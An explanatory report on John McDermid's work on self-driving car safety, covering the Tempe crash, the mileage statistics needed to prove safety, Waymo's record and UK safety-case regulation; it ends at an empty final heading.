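# John McDermid on the safety and regulation of self-driving vehicles

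## John McDermid and his public warnings of 2018 to 2020

John McDermid is a software engineer who became a professor at the University of York in 1987. He works on how to make computer-controlled systems safe and how to show that they are. His early work included checking a 5,000-line program and investigating the fatal failure of a computer-controlled medical device, as he recalled in the University of York's *Staff Spotlight* (2025). In January 2018, according to the University of York's *Professor John McDermid*, he became director of the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, which studied the safety of robots and other autonomous systems with money from Lloyd's Register Foundation, a charity. That year he also began advising Five, also known as Five AI, a developer of self-driving technology. The University of York's *Our team* lists his advisory work on self-driving vehicles for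 the Department for Transport and the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales. The programme has since become the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, which he directs. His newest role is a seat on the Department for Transport's independent panel of scientific advisers, according to the University of York's *John McDermid appointed to Department for Transport’s Science Advisory Council* (2026).

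An automated vehicle can drive itself, for at least part of a journey, without a person controlling or monitoring it. Engineers usually grade driving automation on the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale from 0 to 5, which Morgan explains in *Tort and Autonomous Vehicle Accidents*. Up to level 2, the person is still driving and the system only helps. At level 3, the car drives, but the person may have to take over when prompted. A level 4 car never needs a person to take over, but it works only in limited conditions, as a driverless taxi does. A level 5 car can drive anywhere in all conditions. A level 4 car's operational design domain is the set of conditions, including roads, weather, light and traffic, in which its makers designed it to drive itself.

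McDermid's field also has its own way of setting out proof, the safety case. In it, a developer argues step by step that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular surroundings, and backs each step with evidence. For example, a company that wants to run driverless taxis at night in one town might claim that its cars will stop in time for a person who walks out in front of them. The argument would be that the sensors detect a person in the dark at a certain distance, the software then brakes within a certain time, and the brakes can stop the car in the remaining distance. The evidence would be night-time detection trials, timings of the software and brake tests on wet tarmac. Anyone who doubts the claim can see which part to challenge. If everyone in the night-time trials was standing on a marked crossing, the trials would not establish that the sensors can detect people elsewhere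 on the road, however good the detection rates were.

### The death in Arizona

Investigators found a similar gap after a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. A Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crossing. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. At 45 mph a car covers a little over 110 metres in that time, which is ample room to stop. But the software never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time it registered that a collision was coming, Uber's braking system was not designed to handle the situation.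 Uber had also ruled out automatic emergency braking to soften the impact and left that to the safety driver, the trained person who watches a vehicle under test, who was looking down towards her phone. The driver began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

McDermid commented the next day, when he could have known almost none of this. In the University of York's *Expert Reaction* (2018), he said that such a car should in principle watch pedestrians all the time and try to predict what they will do, whether or not they are on a marked crossing. One of the main problems, he said, was the lack of "good frameworks for assessing safety of such systems, especially where they are learning". Learning makes assessment harder because engineers normally check software by reading the rules that someone wrote. A machine-learning system gets its behaviour from examples, so there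 may be no rule to read, and if it keeps learning after an assessor approves it, it is no longer quite the system that was assessed.

He also thought the law was behind the technology. American states had each passed their own rules, and in Britain the Department for Transport was still considering changes while tests went ahead. He thought the industry should learn from accidents as aviation does. He said driverless cars had no "black boxes", although some manufacturers had put recorders in their development vehicles. He wanted regulators to work out together what a recorder should capture, and the industry to report and analyse incidents as well as accidents.

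The remark about pedestrians has held up very well. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* quotes the federal finding that Uber's design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The point about the law has also held up well. The NTSB counted Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing among the contributing factors. It recommended that the state require developers to apply for permission to test, with a plan for managing the risks that a group of experts would evaluate.

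His complaint about frameworks for learning systems applies less well to the crash. The NTSB gave a distracted operator as the probable cause. It found that poor risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and a lack of adequate measures against the complacency that sets in when someone watches a machine that usually works had contributed. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber's test unit had no standalone safety division and no formal safety plan, and less than five months before the crash it had cut back to a single safety driver per car. Ordinary safety management would probably have caught most of these problems without a new theory of machine learning, and the NTSB recommended that Uber finish putting in a safety management system.

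Uber's car evidently had good recorders, since investigators could time the steering to a hundredth of a second. McDermid wanted a common standard for all vehicles, and shared lessons. Reporting, at least, has improved. In 2021 the US road-safety regulator ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, and Morgan counts 508 reports between July 2021 and December 2023, four of them with serious injuries. He warns that companies had to report a crash whether or not the system was switched on. The order also covers only crashes, whereas McDermid had asked the industry to study both accidents and incidents.

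### Five obstacles

McDermid made a fuller argument two years later, in an article for The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers. The University of York's *The Conversation article* (2020) announced it on 30 July 2020. Elon Musk had just said that Tesla would have fully autonomous cars ready by the end of that year and that no fundamental challenges remained. McDermid, in *5 reasons why self-driving cars are still not on our roads*, answered that there were indeed fundamental challenges, and gave five. (The title is the one that the Irish broadcaster RTÉ used when it reprinted the piece.)

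McDermid started with sensors. A self-driving car combines cameras, radar and usually lidar, which measures distance with lasers. Bad weather, heavy traffic or graffiti on a road sign can all interfere with what they detect. A fully autonomous car has no driver to make up for a poor sensor, so McDermid said the sensors must work in all weather "anywhere on the planet, from Alaska to Zanzibar". He contrasted this requirement with a crash earlier that month, in which a Tesla on Autopilot, a level 2 system, had hit parked vehicles.

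McDermid next discussed machine learning, which turns the sensor data into objects such as "pedestrian" or "street light" and helps to decide whether to brake or swerve. He expected machines to become better than people at detecting and classifying things, but he objected that neither the industry nor the standards bodies had agreed how to train, test or validate such software. A company that had built a safe system would therefore have had no accepted way of showing that it was safe.

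The obstacle McDermid headed "The open road" arises after release, when the car meets roads and objects that were not in its training and its software changes. It is then hard to know whether the new version is as safe as the old one. McDermid asked for proof that the new learning is safe and that the system has not forgotten safe behaviour it used to have. The second requirement is easy to overlook. A programmer who adds a rule for roadworks normally leaves the rule for cyclists alone, whereas retraining a neural network on roadworks can also change its response to cyclists. McDermid wrote as if each car would go on learning by itself, but the difficulty is much the same when a company retrains the software centrally and sends it out as an update.

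His fourth obstacle was regulation. Existing vehicle standards assumed a human driver who could take over in an emergency. Rules were emerging for single functions, such as automated lane keeping, and there was one international standard for autonomous systems, but in McDermid's view it left the three technical problems unsolved. He claimed that without recognised regulations and standards, no self-driving car would reach the open road, whether people considered it safe or not. The fifth obstacle was social acceptance, both by potential buyers and by everyone else who shares the road with these cars. He wanted the public involved in decisions about introducing the cars, and warned that people might otherwise reject the technology.

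McDermid held that the industry must solve the first three to help overcome the last two. He did not explain why, but his reasoning can be inferred. A regulator cannot set a pass mark for machine learning when engineers disagree about what a good test is, and the public can judge the cars by little except their accidents until someone produces evidence of safety. So he ended by calling for collaboration on making the car safe, on evidence and on approval, without which "these cars will remain on the test track for years to come".

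McDermid was running a research programme on assurance when he concluded that the industry lacked it. He was also advising Five, a would-be competitor of Tesla. Neither fact makes him wrong, and the shared methods he called for would have meant as much work for Five as for Tesla. But the article is one expert's opinion and presents no data of its own, and later events are a better check on it.

### What happened afterwards

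By the time McDermid was writing, Waymo, the robotaxi company that leads the American market, had already driven its first 10 million miles on public roads. Kothari reports in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Waymo had covered more than 200 million autonomous miles by August 2026. Tesla's robotaxi fleet has passed 10 million, though it is unclear how many of those miles had a person supervising. Some of Tesla's taxis in Austin and Dallas have no steering wheel or pedals.

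Whether driverless taxis refute McDermid depends on which kind of car he meant. The article describes full autonomy, which it calls level 5, as completing a journey without human input. Level 4 taxis do that, so by this description he was wrong. But he also set the standard that sensors should work from Alaska to Zanzibar, which implies a car that can drive anywhere, and the taxis are not a counterexample to that. Their operators made the problem smaller by choosing a city and a set of conditions and working on being good enough there. The article's main weakness as a forecast is that it never mentions such limits, known as the operational design domain, so a reader in 2020 would not have learned from it that a company could put a driverless car on the road without first building one that could drive anywhere.

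The claim about regulation is harder to defend, because it covered every self-driving car. The vast majority of Tesla's robotaxis run in Texas and Florida, which Kothari notes have fewer restrictions than other states. Companies there did not have to wait for the engineers to agree. Events in Britain have been closer to what McDermid expected. O'Malley (2026) reports in *Driverless cars are a progressive cause* that Waymo, Wayve and Baidu were all testing in London by October 2026, and that Wayve had begun to carry passengers, but with a safety driver in the car.

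There is more agreement on machine learning now than there was in 2020. In December 2024 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, a 172-page specification for AI in mass-produced road vehicles. It concentrates on machine learning and describes the properties a developer can use to build a convincing claim that a system poses no unreasonable risk. Parts of its published table of contents seem to address McDermid's second and third obstacles. It lists chapters on designing and checking training data, on testing the trained system, and on the period after release. The last of these covers data from the field, periodic re-evaluation of the safety argument, and retraining followed by fresh validation and approval.

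Engineers now have a common account of the work, but McDermid wanted more. The specification does not cover particular methods in detail, including deep neural networks, the kind of software self-driving cars mostly depend on, and ISO already lists it for revision. A procedure for re-approving a retrained car also does not establish whether a given car still drives as well as it did before retraining. The specification is not quite independent support for McDermid's view of the problem either, since Simon Burton, now his colleague at York, led its development.

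The problem of social acceptance has eased least in Britain, for reasons that cast some doubt on McDermid's ordering. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* found that most Londoners feel uncomfortable about the cars but tend to believe they will one day be as safe as human-driven ones. *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* (Jervis, 2026) reports that British people fear job losses most. The GMB union has asked for a slower rollout to protect taxi and private hire drivers. Better sensors and safety arguments don't help a taxi driver who expects to lose his living, and proof that the cars work might well worry him more. McDermid's other suggestion, to involve the public in the decisions, seems more useful here.

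McDermid was plainly right about what Musk actually forecast. Six years later, the system Tesla sells to private owners still has "Supervised" in its name. In his 2025 interview with the University of York, McDermid was still pointing to the difficulty of showing that a system will cope with every situation it might meet, when people have traditionally relied on human ingenuity to do so. His example was the air traffic controllers who re-routed flights over the Atlantic on 11 September 2001 with no plan or precedent. Tesla has a smaller version of this problem with its two-seat Cybercab, which has no steering wheel and which it has begun to offer to selected private buyers. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) reports Musk's admission that when a Cybercab gets stuck, Tesla staff have to move it remotely because the software that would let an owner do so is not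 finished.

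## Why miles driven do not prove a self-driving car safe

Five published the proposal *Certification of Highly Automated Vehicles for Use on UK Roads* (Koopman, Hierons and Khastgir, 2019) a year before McDermid's article for The Conversation. McDermid is one of its ten other contributors, listed with affiliations to the University of York and Five. No passage is attributed to an individual, so although McDermid put his name to the argument, someone else may have written it.

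Five could not hope to match Waymo's mileage, so it would have benefited from a rule that gave little credit for mileage. But most of the argument is arithmetic, which anyone can check.

### The argument against counting miles

Koopman and colleagues argue that road layouts, lighting, weather, speeds, sensors and other people's behaviour combine in more ways than a test fleet can encounter, even in a narrow operational design domain. A car might pass thousands of children and drive through months of rain without encountering a child in a dark raincoat who steps out from behind a van.

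They add that it would take "billions of highly varied miles" to show statistically that a car is even as safe as a human driver, and that a developer would have to repeat them for every build of the hardware and software. When engineers change the software to fix a fault found in testing, they may break something that used to work, so the testing has to start again. McDermid raised the same worry under his own name in 2020.

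The main problems with using miles driven as proof of safety are that serious harm is rare, so the sample has to be enormous, and that the car and the roads keep changing while the company collects it. Variety is a smaller problem than it looks. If the test miles are a fair sample of the miles the car will drive later, rare combinations of circumstances will turn up in testing about as often as they do afterwards, and the crash rate will already include them.

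### How many miles are enough

Suppose a car is involved in serious injuries at a rate of r per mile, and each mile is independent of the others. The chance of driving n miles without a serious injury is (1 − r)^n, which is very close to e^(−rn). A clean record is good evidence only if a dangerous car would be unlikely to achieve it, and statisticians usually set the threshold at a 5% chance. Setting e^(−rn) to 0.05 gives rn = 3.0, or n = 3.0/r. After that many clean miles, a company can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below r, meaning that a car with a rate of r or higher would have had at most a 5% chance of achieving the same record.

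Koopman and colleagues put the British rate for 2016 at one reported serious injury for every 12.6 million miles. A self-driving car would have to drive about 38 million miles without a serious injury to show that it matches this rate. They thought the public would want the collision rate at least halved, and showing that the serious injury rate is half as high would take about 76 million miles without a serious injury.

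A car twice as safe as the average driver would also probably fail a test that allowed no serious injuries in 38 million miles. It would average 1.5 over that distance and have none only 22% of the time. After one injury, the required distance rises to about 60 million miles, and after two to about 79 million.

None of this comes to billions of miles, though the total needed for deaths is closer. Koopman and colleagues estimated that halving deaths would save over a thousand lives a year in the UK, where people drove 327 billion miles in 2016. That implies roughly one death for every 160 million miles, so self-driving cars would need nearly 500 million miles without a death to show that they match human drivers, and nearly a billion to show half the human death rate. "Billions" therefore overstates the death-free miles needed to show human-level safety, but it is a fair figure for a company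 that wants to prove a modest improvement in deaths or measure its death rate precisely.

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far automated vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. In their abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers*, they conclude that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety". They used the American death rate for 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3.0 by that rate (n = 3.0/r) shows that the vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death.

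Their figure of 8.8 billion miles is the distance a fleet would need to drive to measure its own death rate to within 20%, if that rate were about the human one. The fleet would be involved in about 96 deaths while the company took the measurement. Chance makes a count vary by roughly its square root, so a count of 96 typically varies by about 10. The 95% range is about twice that in either direction, or 20% of the count.

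| What the company wants to show, at 95% confidence | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| Serious injuries no more frequent than Britain's average, with none on the record | 38 million |
| Serious injuries half as frequent, with none on the record | 76 million |
| Deaths no more frequent than the US average, with none on the record | 275 million |
| A car with a death rate 20% below the US average is safer than human drivers | 5 billion |
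| The car's death rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion |

Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 400 years to cover 8.8 billion miles. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, calls the calculation "just silly", since 100,000 cars driving for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would need only 14 years. He is right that the time depends on the fleet. Going by the totals that Quartz (2026) and Waymo give, Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026. At that pace, Waymo could drive 38 million miles on one version of its software in about ten weeks. The 275 million miles needed to assess deaths would take about 16 months, and a company that froze its software for that long would have to leave known faults in place.

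### Counting takeovers instead

California requires developers to report disengagements, when a person takes over from the car during a test. Because serious injuries are so rare, some people measure safety by the miles between disengagements instead. Koopman and colleagues objected that this figure can be statistically meaningless and can do harm. A company can raise it by testing on easy roads or by discouraging its safety drivers from intervening, and a safety driver who hesitates may let the car hit someone.

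The number of miles between takeovers is also a noisy measure. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) points out that safety drivers sometimes take over when nothing is wrong, or because the ride is uncomfortable. At other times neither the driver nor the car recognises a danger, and only luck prevents a crash. Drivers may also watch a better car less closely, through the complacency that investigators found after the death in Tempe. The miles between takeovers can therefore rise because the car has improved or because the driver has stopped watching.

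Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, had earlier fitted forecasting models to 528 disengagements from 51 months of Waymo's testing. Their best estimate was a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement. They recommend using such forecasts to plan tests but advise against using them to judge safety. Even when the trend has improved over many versions, the latest version can be worse, and the forecast would not change until the car failed.

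### What Five proposed

Koopman and colleagues still wanted to test cars on public roads, mainly to find out what a car has to cope with. Test fleets would look for odd signs, misleading maps, vandalised markings, local driving habits and places where the sensors fail. Each discovery would lead to a new requirement, a new test case or a correction to the simulator. Engineers would also use hazard analysis, as aircraft makers do, to work out in advance how faults could lead to danger.

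If a test car met a cyclist swerving round an open car door, engineers would rebuild the scene in a simulator, then vary the cyclist's speed, the gap and the light until they found a combination in which the software failed. Koopman and colleagues wanted developers to choose tests by the severity of an outcome as well as its likelihood, because a sample of ordinary driving rarely includes the situations that cause deaths. A machine-readable highway code would set the standard for good driving, including exceptions such as when a car may cross the centre line to pass an obstruction.

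An independent test house would then run the tests for a British certification authority. It would keep some scenarios secret and tell a developer only the general kind of failure, such as one involving a cyclist, to discourage tuning the software to the tests. Auditors would check how the company developed and updated its software. Approval would cover one operational design domain, and the company would need further certification to go beyond it.

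The scheme handles software changes much better than mileage does, because a developer can rerun its whole library of scenes after each change. But a car braking for a simulated cyclist is evidence that it would brake for a real one only to the extent that the simulated camera and radar signals are realistic. Koopman and colleagues called the quality of simulation "a critical issue" and did not settle how to measure what share of possible situations the tests had covered. So they had no pass mark to replace the one they rejected, and a developer would still need real miles to check its simulator. In his later policy work, McDermid proposed that developers combine such evidence in a safety case.

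### Evidence from before the road

The formula n = 3.0/r does not account for anything a company did before testing began. Lorenzo Strigini, one of Zhao's co-authors, argues in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Strigini, 2025) that this is unrealistic, because nobody would develop a vehicle without taking many precautions that give some confidence in it beforehand.

Zhao and colleagues calculated how much such confidence helps. In their example, an assessor is already 90% confident that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers, measured by deaths. For the remaining 10%, they assume the worst case, a death rate just above the human one, because a car that barely fails the standard is the hardest to detect.

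An assessor who starts 90% confident that the car is the good one has odds of 9 to 1. Reaching 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1, so the odds must grow by a factor of about 2.1. Driving n miles without a death multiplies them by about e^(n × 1.08 × 10^−8), so 69 million miles are enough. An assessor who starts 10% confident has odds of 1 to 9 and must multiply them by 171, which takes 476 million miles. Starting from 50% takes about 273 million miles, almost exactly RAND's figure.

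The saving therefore comes from the 90%, and it is hard to see how a company would justify that number. Zhao and colleagues suggest a simple safety subsystem that can stop the car without machine learning and that engineers can verify by traditional methods. This is a sensible design, but something still has to recognise that the car should stop, and in a busy street that will often be machine learning. Zhao and colleagues say that how to support such strong beliefs needs more research.

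Once people have died, the method can also require far more miles than RAND's. With 43 deaths on record, the assessor who began 90% confident would need 79 billion miles to show a death rate 20% below the human one, compared with 5 billion under RAND's method.

All these figures assume that the death rate stays constant. Zhao and colleagues extended the method to a new software version or a new city, after 69 million miles without a death with the old version or in the old city. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no extra miles to meet the human standard. At 99% confidence it needs about 19 million, and at 80% about 170 million. The last figure is more than the old version needed from scratch, because the assessor had a strong prior belief in the old version's safety but has only a comparison for the new one. This approach falls between counting every old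 mile and counting none, as Koopman and colleagues would. But the required mileage depends heavily on a judgement about the update that road testing has not yet checked.

Strigini still accepts RAND's conclusion when the only evidence is distance driven. He adds that strong claims remain hard to prove even with his own method.

### What Waymo's record settles

Waymo now has enough miles to test the argument, having counted 271.3 million driverless miles up to the end of June 2026. It estimates that human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have been in about 1,020 injury crashes. Its cars were in about 180, or 82% fewer, regardless of fault. A count of 180 would vary by chance by only about 30 either way, so chance can't explain the gap.

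The comparison could still be unfair. People don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo scales up the human figure, assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo also adjusts for which parts of each city its cars use, but not for the time of day. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Attentive, sober drivers would be a stricter benchmark, but nobody has good figures for how far they drive.

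The percentage also depends heavily on how often local human drivers crash. It is 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles, mostly because the human injury-crash rate is nearly three times as high in San Francisco as in Los Angeles.

*Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (TechSpot, 2026) reports an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Understanding AI reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes in 2025 and judged that the one most clearly Waymo's fault was caused by a mechanical failure, not the driving software.

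Waymo's cars seem to have injured far fewer people on these streets than human drivers would have. There is now enough data to estimate the rate of serious crashes too. Waymo's percentages imply about three crashes with a serious injury or a death in 271 million miles, compared with 58 for human drivers. The true rate is therefore probably no worse than one per 35 million miles. That would be below half the British rate in the Five proposal, although British and American police grade injuries differently and the British figure covers all roads.

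But Waymo collected these miles mostly by running a taxi service. Kalra and Paddock asked whether a company could prove its cars safe before releasing them, and this evidence came afterwards. Waymo treats the crash record as a later check and relies on its safety case to decide whether a release is safe enough.

The record is much weaker evidence about deaths. At the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about three over the distance Waymo's cars have driven. Even if Waymo's cars had been in no fatal crashes, that distance would be just short of the 275 million miles needed to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than the human one. One fatal crash would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two to about 580 million.

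Waymo does not publish a separate death rate because it says it has not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. It includes deaths in its serious category, so that category can contain at most about three fatal crashes. Waymo's death rate could therefore be anywhere from zero to roughly the human rate. This comparison is rough because the national rate includes freeways and counts deaths, while Waymo counts each of its vehicles in a crash.

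Fewer deaths are likely because serious crashes have dropped, and because Waymo's cars don't drive drunk and are designed to keep to the speed limit. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver, but those results depend on Waymo's own simulator. A technology could in principle prevent most serious injuries and still cause a few deaths of a new kind, which is partly why Waymo counts deaths and serious injuries together.

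### New software, new roads and other companies

Waymo's total mileage covers many software releases, and the current release probably did not drive most of those miles. Schneier on Security quotes a neurosurgeon who compares Waymo's safety record to a drug trial with results so good that doctors stop it early, but a drug stays the same throughout a trial. The consistent results across releases are better evidence that Waymo has a good way of deciding when to release software than that any particular release is safe.

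The 271.3 million miles come from just five areas: Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. None of them gets much snow. According to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026), Waymo was running in 13 areas by November 2026 and had allowed freeway driving in five. Waymo's human benchmarks leave out freeways, where it says it has driven too little for a comparison.

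That gap mattered in November, when California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo off the state's freeways. Price (2026), in *California DMV boots Waymo robotaxis off state freeways after string of incidents*, reports that the department called the cars' incursions into construction zones an imminent hazard. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country while maintaining that there had been no collisions or injuries. If so, its injury figures would not include these incidents, however many miles it drove. Five's plan to certify each operational design domain separately looks sensible, as does McDermid's 2018 demand that the industry study incidents as well as accidents. Waymo's published record also does not cover the London streets where it is testing, so the same caution applies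 there.

Another developer also cannot use Waymo's miles as evidence, since its sensors, software and testing methods are different. Even if Tesla's 10 million robotaxi miles had all been unsupervised and free of serious injuries, they would show only that its rate of serious injuries is below about one in 3.3 million miles. Human drivers on the streets where Waymo operates have about one serious crash per 4.8 million miles, which is already below that limit.

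## What McDermid's policy work asks developers to show

A British regulator will have to decide whether to allow a self-driving car on the road before the car has much of a crash record there. The UK Government's *Responsible Innovation in Self-Driving Vehicles* (2022) sets out what the developer should show the regulator first. The government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation wrote the document after interviewing 32 experts, and credits John McDermid and Jack Stilgoe, a professor of science and technology policy at University College London, with helping to shape its 46 recommendations. McDermid advised on the document, but the centre does not identify which ideas were his.

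### Why the centre set no number

The centre saw no empirical way to settle "how safe is safe enough". People are less tolerant of risks that are new, artificial and outside their control, so a car that is somewhat safer than a human driver may still not be safe enough for them. The centre cited a small survey suggesting that people who think of self-driving cars as they do of trains or aircraft might expect the cars to be 100 times safer than human-driven ones. It also wanted to know who gets hurt, because total deaths could fall while more cyclists die, and a single rate per million miles would hide that.

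These are good reasons not to rely on a single number, but weaker reasons to have no number at all. A regulator could set a maximum injury rate and still ask how the injuries are distributed across groups. Without a threshold, two assessors who agree about all of a developer's evidence can still disagree about whether to approve the car. The centre expected a tolerable level of risk to emerge as the cars were gradually introduced, so the first people to share the road with them would do so before anyone had settled on that level.

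The centre asked instead for safety by design. Engineers would analyse what could go wrong while they were still designing the car, and let the results shape it. The centre gave four principles for software, which engineers already use for conventional systems:

1. Engineers define safety requirements that deal with the software's contribution to hazards.
2. They preserve the intent of those requirements when they break them down into more detailed ones.
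3. The software meets the requirements.
4. Engineers identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour of the software.

Engineers often add a fifth principle and call the set "4+1". The fifth requires more confidence that they have followed the other four when the software contributes more to the risk.

The death in Tempe shows why meeting requirements is not enough. In *Safety, Complexity, and Automated Driving*, Burton, McDermid and colleagues (2021) recount that Uber's software classified Elaine Herzberg variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and started predicting her path afresh each time the classification changed. Every component could have met a specification to classify each object and then predict its path from its class, even though the car as a whole lost track of where she was going. Under the second principle, engineers check that such a specification still serves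 its purpose of avoiding hitting people. Under the fourth, they would ask what happens when an object's classification keeps changing.

### What a developer would submit

The authorised self-driving entity is the company that puts a car forward for authorisation and answers for how it drives. The centre wanted the company to start with the operational design domain, which would have to include every kind of road user the car could reasonably be expected to meet. Before using the cars anywhere, the company would check that the place matched the domain, so if a route had a level crossing, the domain would have to include level crossings. The company would also report how well its training data fitted the domain. The centre cites Philip Koopman's example of a system that failed to identify people in high-visibility clothing because its testers had avoided construction zones.

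Road rules leave a lot to the driver's judgement, with phrases such as "when it is safe to do so". The company would therefore write a Safe and Ethical Operating Concept (SEOC), a public statement of the constraints on the car's behaviour and which take priority when they conflict. Under the SEOC, the car would have to follow the road rules, minimise collisions that are its fault, reduce the risk of other collisions, and treat road users fairly. The SEOC would also cover handing over to a user-in-charge, a person in the vehicle who need not monitor the driving but must be fit to take over when asked. If that person did not respond, the car would have to keep driving safely and bring itself to a safe stop.

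The safety management system would describe how the company deals with failed tests and collisions, trains its staff and keeps its safety documents up to date. The safety case report would summarise the argument and evidence that the car follows its SEOC. A licensed company, known as a no-user-in-charge operator, would also have to oversee cars running with no user-in-charge. It would submit its own safety case report and have a safety management system covering matters such as maintenance and the recovery of broken-down vehicles.

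An authorisation authority would decide whether the car may drive itself. It would consider the safety case report, independent audits of the safety management system, and records of "notifiable events", which include traffic offences and other departures from the SEOC. An in-use regulator would keep assessing the same evidence once the cars were on the road, and could restrict where they drive or, in serious cases, withdraw their authorisation.

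The public would get an accessible summary of the safety case report, including the car's limits. The recommendations are inconsistent about whether to publish the whole SEOC or only a summary. A summary could leave out the priorities between constraints, which outsiders would probably most want to argue about. The in-use regulator would publish regular reports on how safe the cars had proved, and investigators would publish their findings and evidence after serious incidents.

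The centre would expect a new safety case report if the company extended what the car can do, or changed the priorities in the SEOC in a way that might shift risk between classes of road user. It would not expect one for a change to path planning that saves energy, or for renaming the software's internal labels. The energy-saving change could still affect safety, since a car can save energy by braking less, which might mean leaving smaller gaps. Neither set of examples includes retraining the software that recognises objects, although McDermid had warned in 2020 that a car might lose safe behaviour when it learned something new. The centre left the authorisation authority to define the full scheme.

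### Two conflicts on the road

An annex to the centre's report sketches part of a SEOC, with eight constraints. The car should avoid collisions, for example, keep a safe distance, stay on the road and avoid discomfort to its passengers. Some priorities are fixed, so the car may brake hard enough to hurt its passengers' comfort if that prevents a collision. Others depend on the situation. The annex works through what the car should do when an authorised person, such as a police officer directing traffic, gives it an instruction:

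| If following the instruction would mean | The car should |
|---|---|
| Hitting something | Avoid the collision |
| Driving closer to something than its normal safe distance | Follow the instruction |
| Leaving the road | Stay on the road |
| Worrying people nearby about their safety | Follow the instruction |

The rule about leaving the road is questionable. Police officers sometimes wave traffic onto a verge to get round a crash. The car would not follow their directions unless the situation fell under a separate constraint that allows it to leave the road to reduce the overall risk. But because the priorities are written down, a police officer could spot the problem before anyone built the car.

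The centre also mentions double white lines as something a SEOC would have to interpret, but doesn't work through a case. The Highway Code lets a driver cross a solid white line to overtake a cyclist travelling at 10 mph or less, if it is safe and the road is clear. Suppose a self-driving car comes up behind such a cyclist on a country road. It would pass too close to the cyclist if it overtook without crossing the line, and might meet an oncoming car if it crossed. It can avoid both by waiting, but the SEOC is also supposed to balance safety against making progress. A sensible SEOC would put avoiding a collision and keeping a safe distance above making progress, so the car would wait until it had enough clear road.

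At 30 mph, a self-driving car gains about 9 metres a second on a cyclist doing 10 mph. It needs to gain roughly 30 metres to pull out, pass and pull back in, which takes a little over three seconds. In that time it travels 45 metres, and an oncoming car at 60 mph travels 90. The self-driving car therefore needs at least 135 metres of clear road, before any safety margin.

The safety case would need evidence that the sensors can detect an oncoming car or motorcycle at that distance, including in rain and at dusk if the operational design domain covers them. It would also need evidence that the car waits when a bend hides the road, and that it measures the cyclist's speed well enough to tell 10 mph from 13. Engineers could vary the speeds and distances in a simulator, repeat some of the tests on a track, and then check records of real journeys for times when the car crossed the line without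 enough clear road.

### Why not a fixed test?

*Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), a more technical framework from the engineering company HORIBA MIRA, is dated six weeks before the centre's publication. HORIBA MIRA wrote it for the Department for Transport with the University of York, the transport research company TRL, and the developer Five, which therefore helped to design the approval process for companies like itself. The framework lists McDermid as one of four contributors from York but does not attribute any passage to him. Its list of what a manufacturer's safety management system should include is nearly word for word the same as the one in the centre's annex, and McDermid is the only individual credited in both documents. He or a York colleague may well have drafted the list.

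The framework covers driverless pods and shuttles with a top speed of 20 mph. HORIBA MIRA reasoned that fixed tests suit established technology, such as crash protection, but not self-driving vehicles, because engineers had no standard method for them and the technology was changing too fast. With a safety case report, a developer can choose its evidence and explain why it is enough, and the regulator can ask for more detail about a shuttle on busy city streets than about one in its own lane. The regulator would normally read only the report, because the full safety case might be impractical to scrutinise, but could demand the rest.

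HORIBA MIRA also rejected a single target for deaths or injuries. It found no new form of transport, in any industry, that had been required to establish its death and injury rates before large-scale commercial use. The abridged version, HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2023), rejects a minimum mileage too.

This framework is stricter than the centre's in several ways. A company could not test a shuttle in Greenwich and Coventry and then run it in Milton Keynes. If a change to a machine-learning component significantly affected safety, the company would have to assess the component as a new one. This partly fills the centre's gap on retraining. HORIBA MIRA would also prohibit software that keeps learning in service unless the developer could show that a failure would not affect safety or that any changes would stay within limits it had already checked. The developer would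 have to record a failure if a car did not detect a pedestrian, even if the pedestrian did not step in front of it.

HORIBA MIRA also wanted regulators to carry out or witness significant physical testing of the complete vehicle. It worried that "overly-ambitious promises and financial commitments" might push companies to launch too early. A developer with a safety case would therefore still face tests, but it could choose many of them and would have to defend its choices.

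### The doubt that remains

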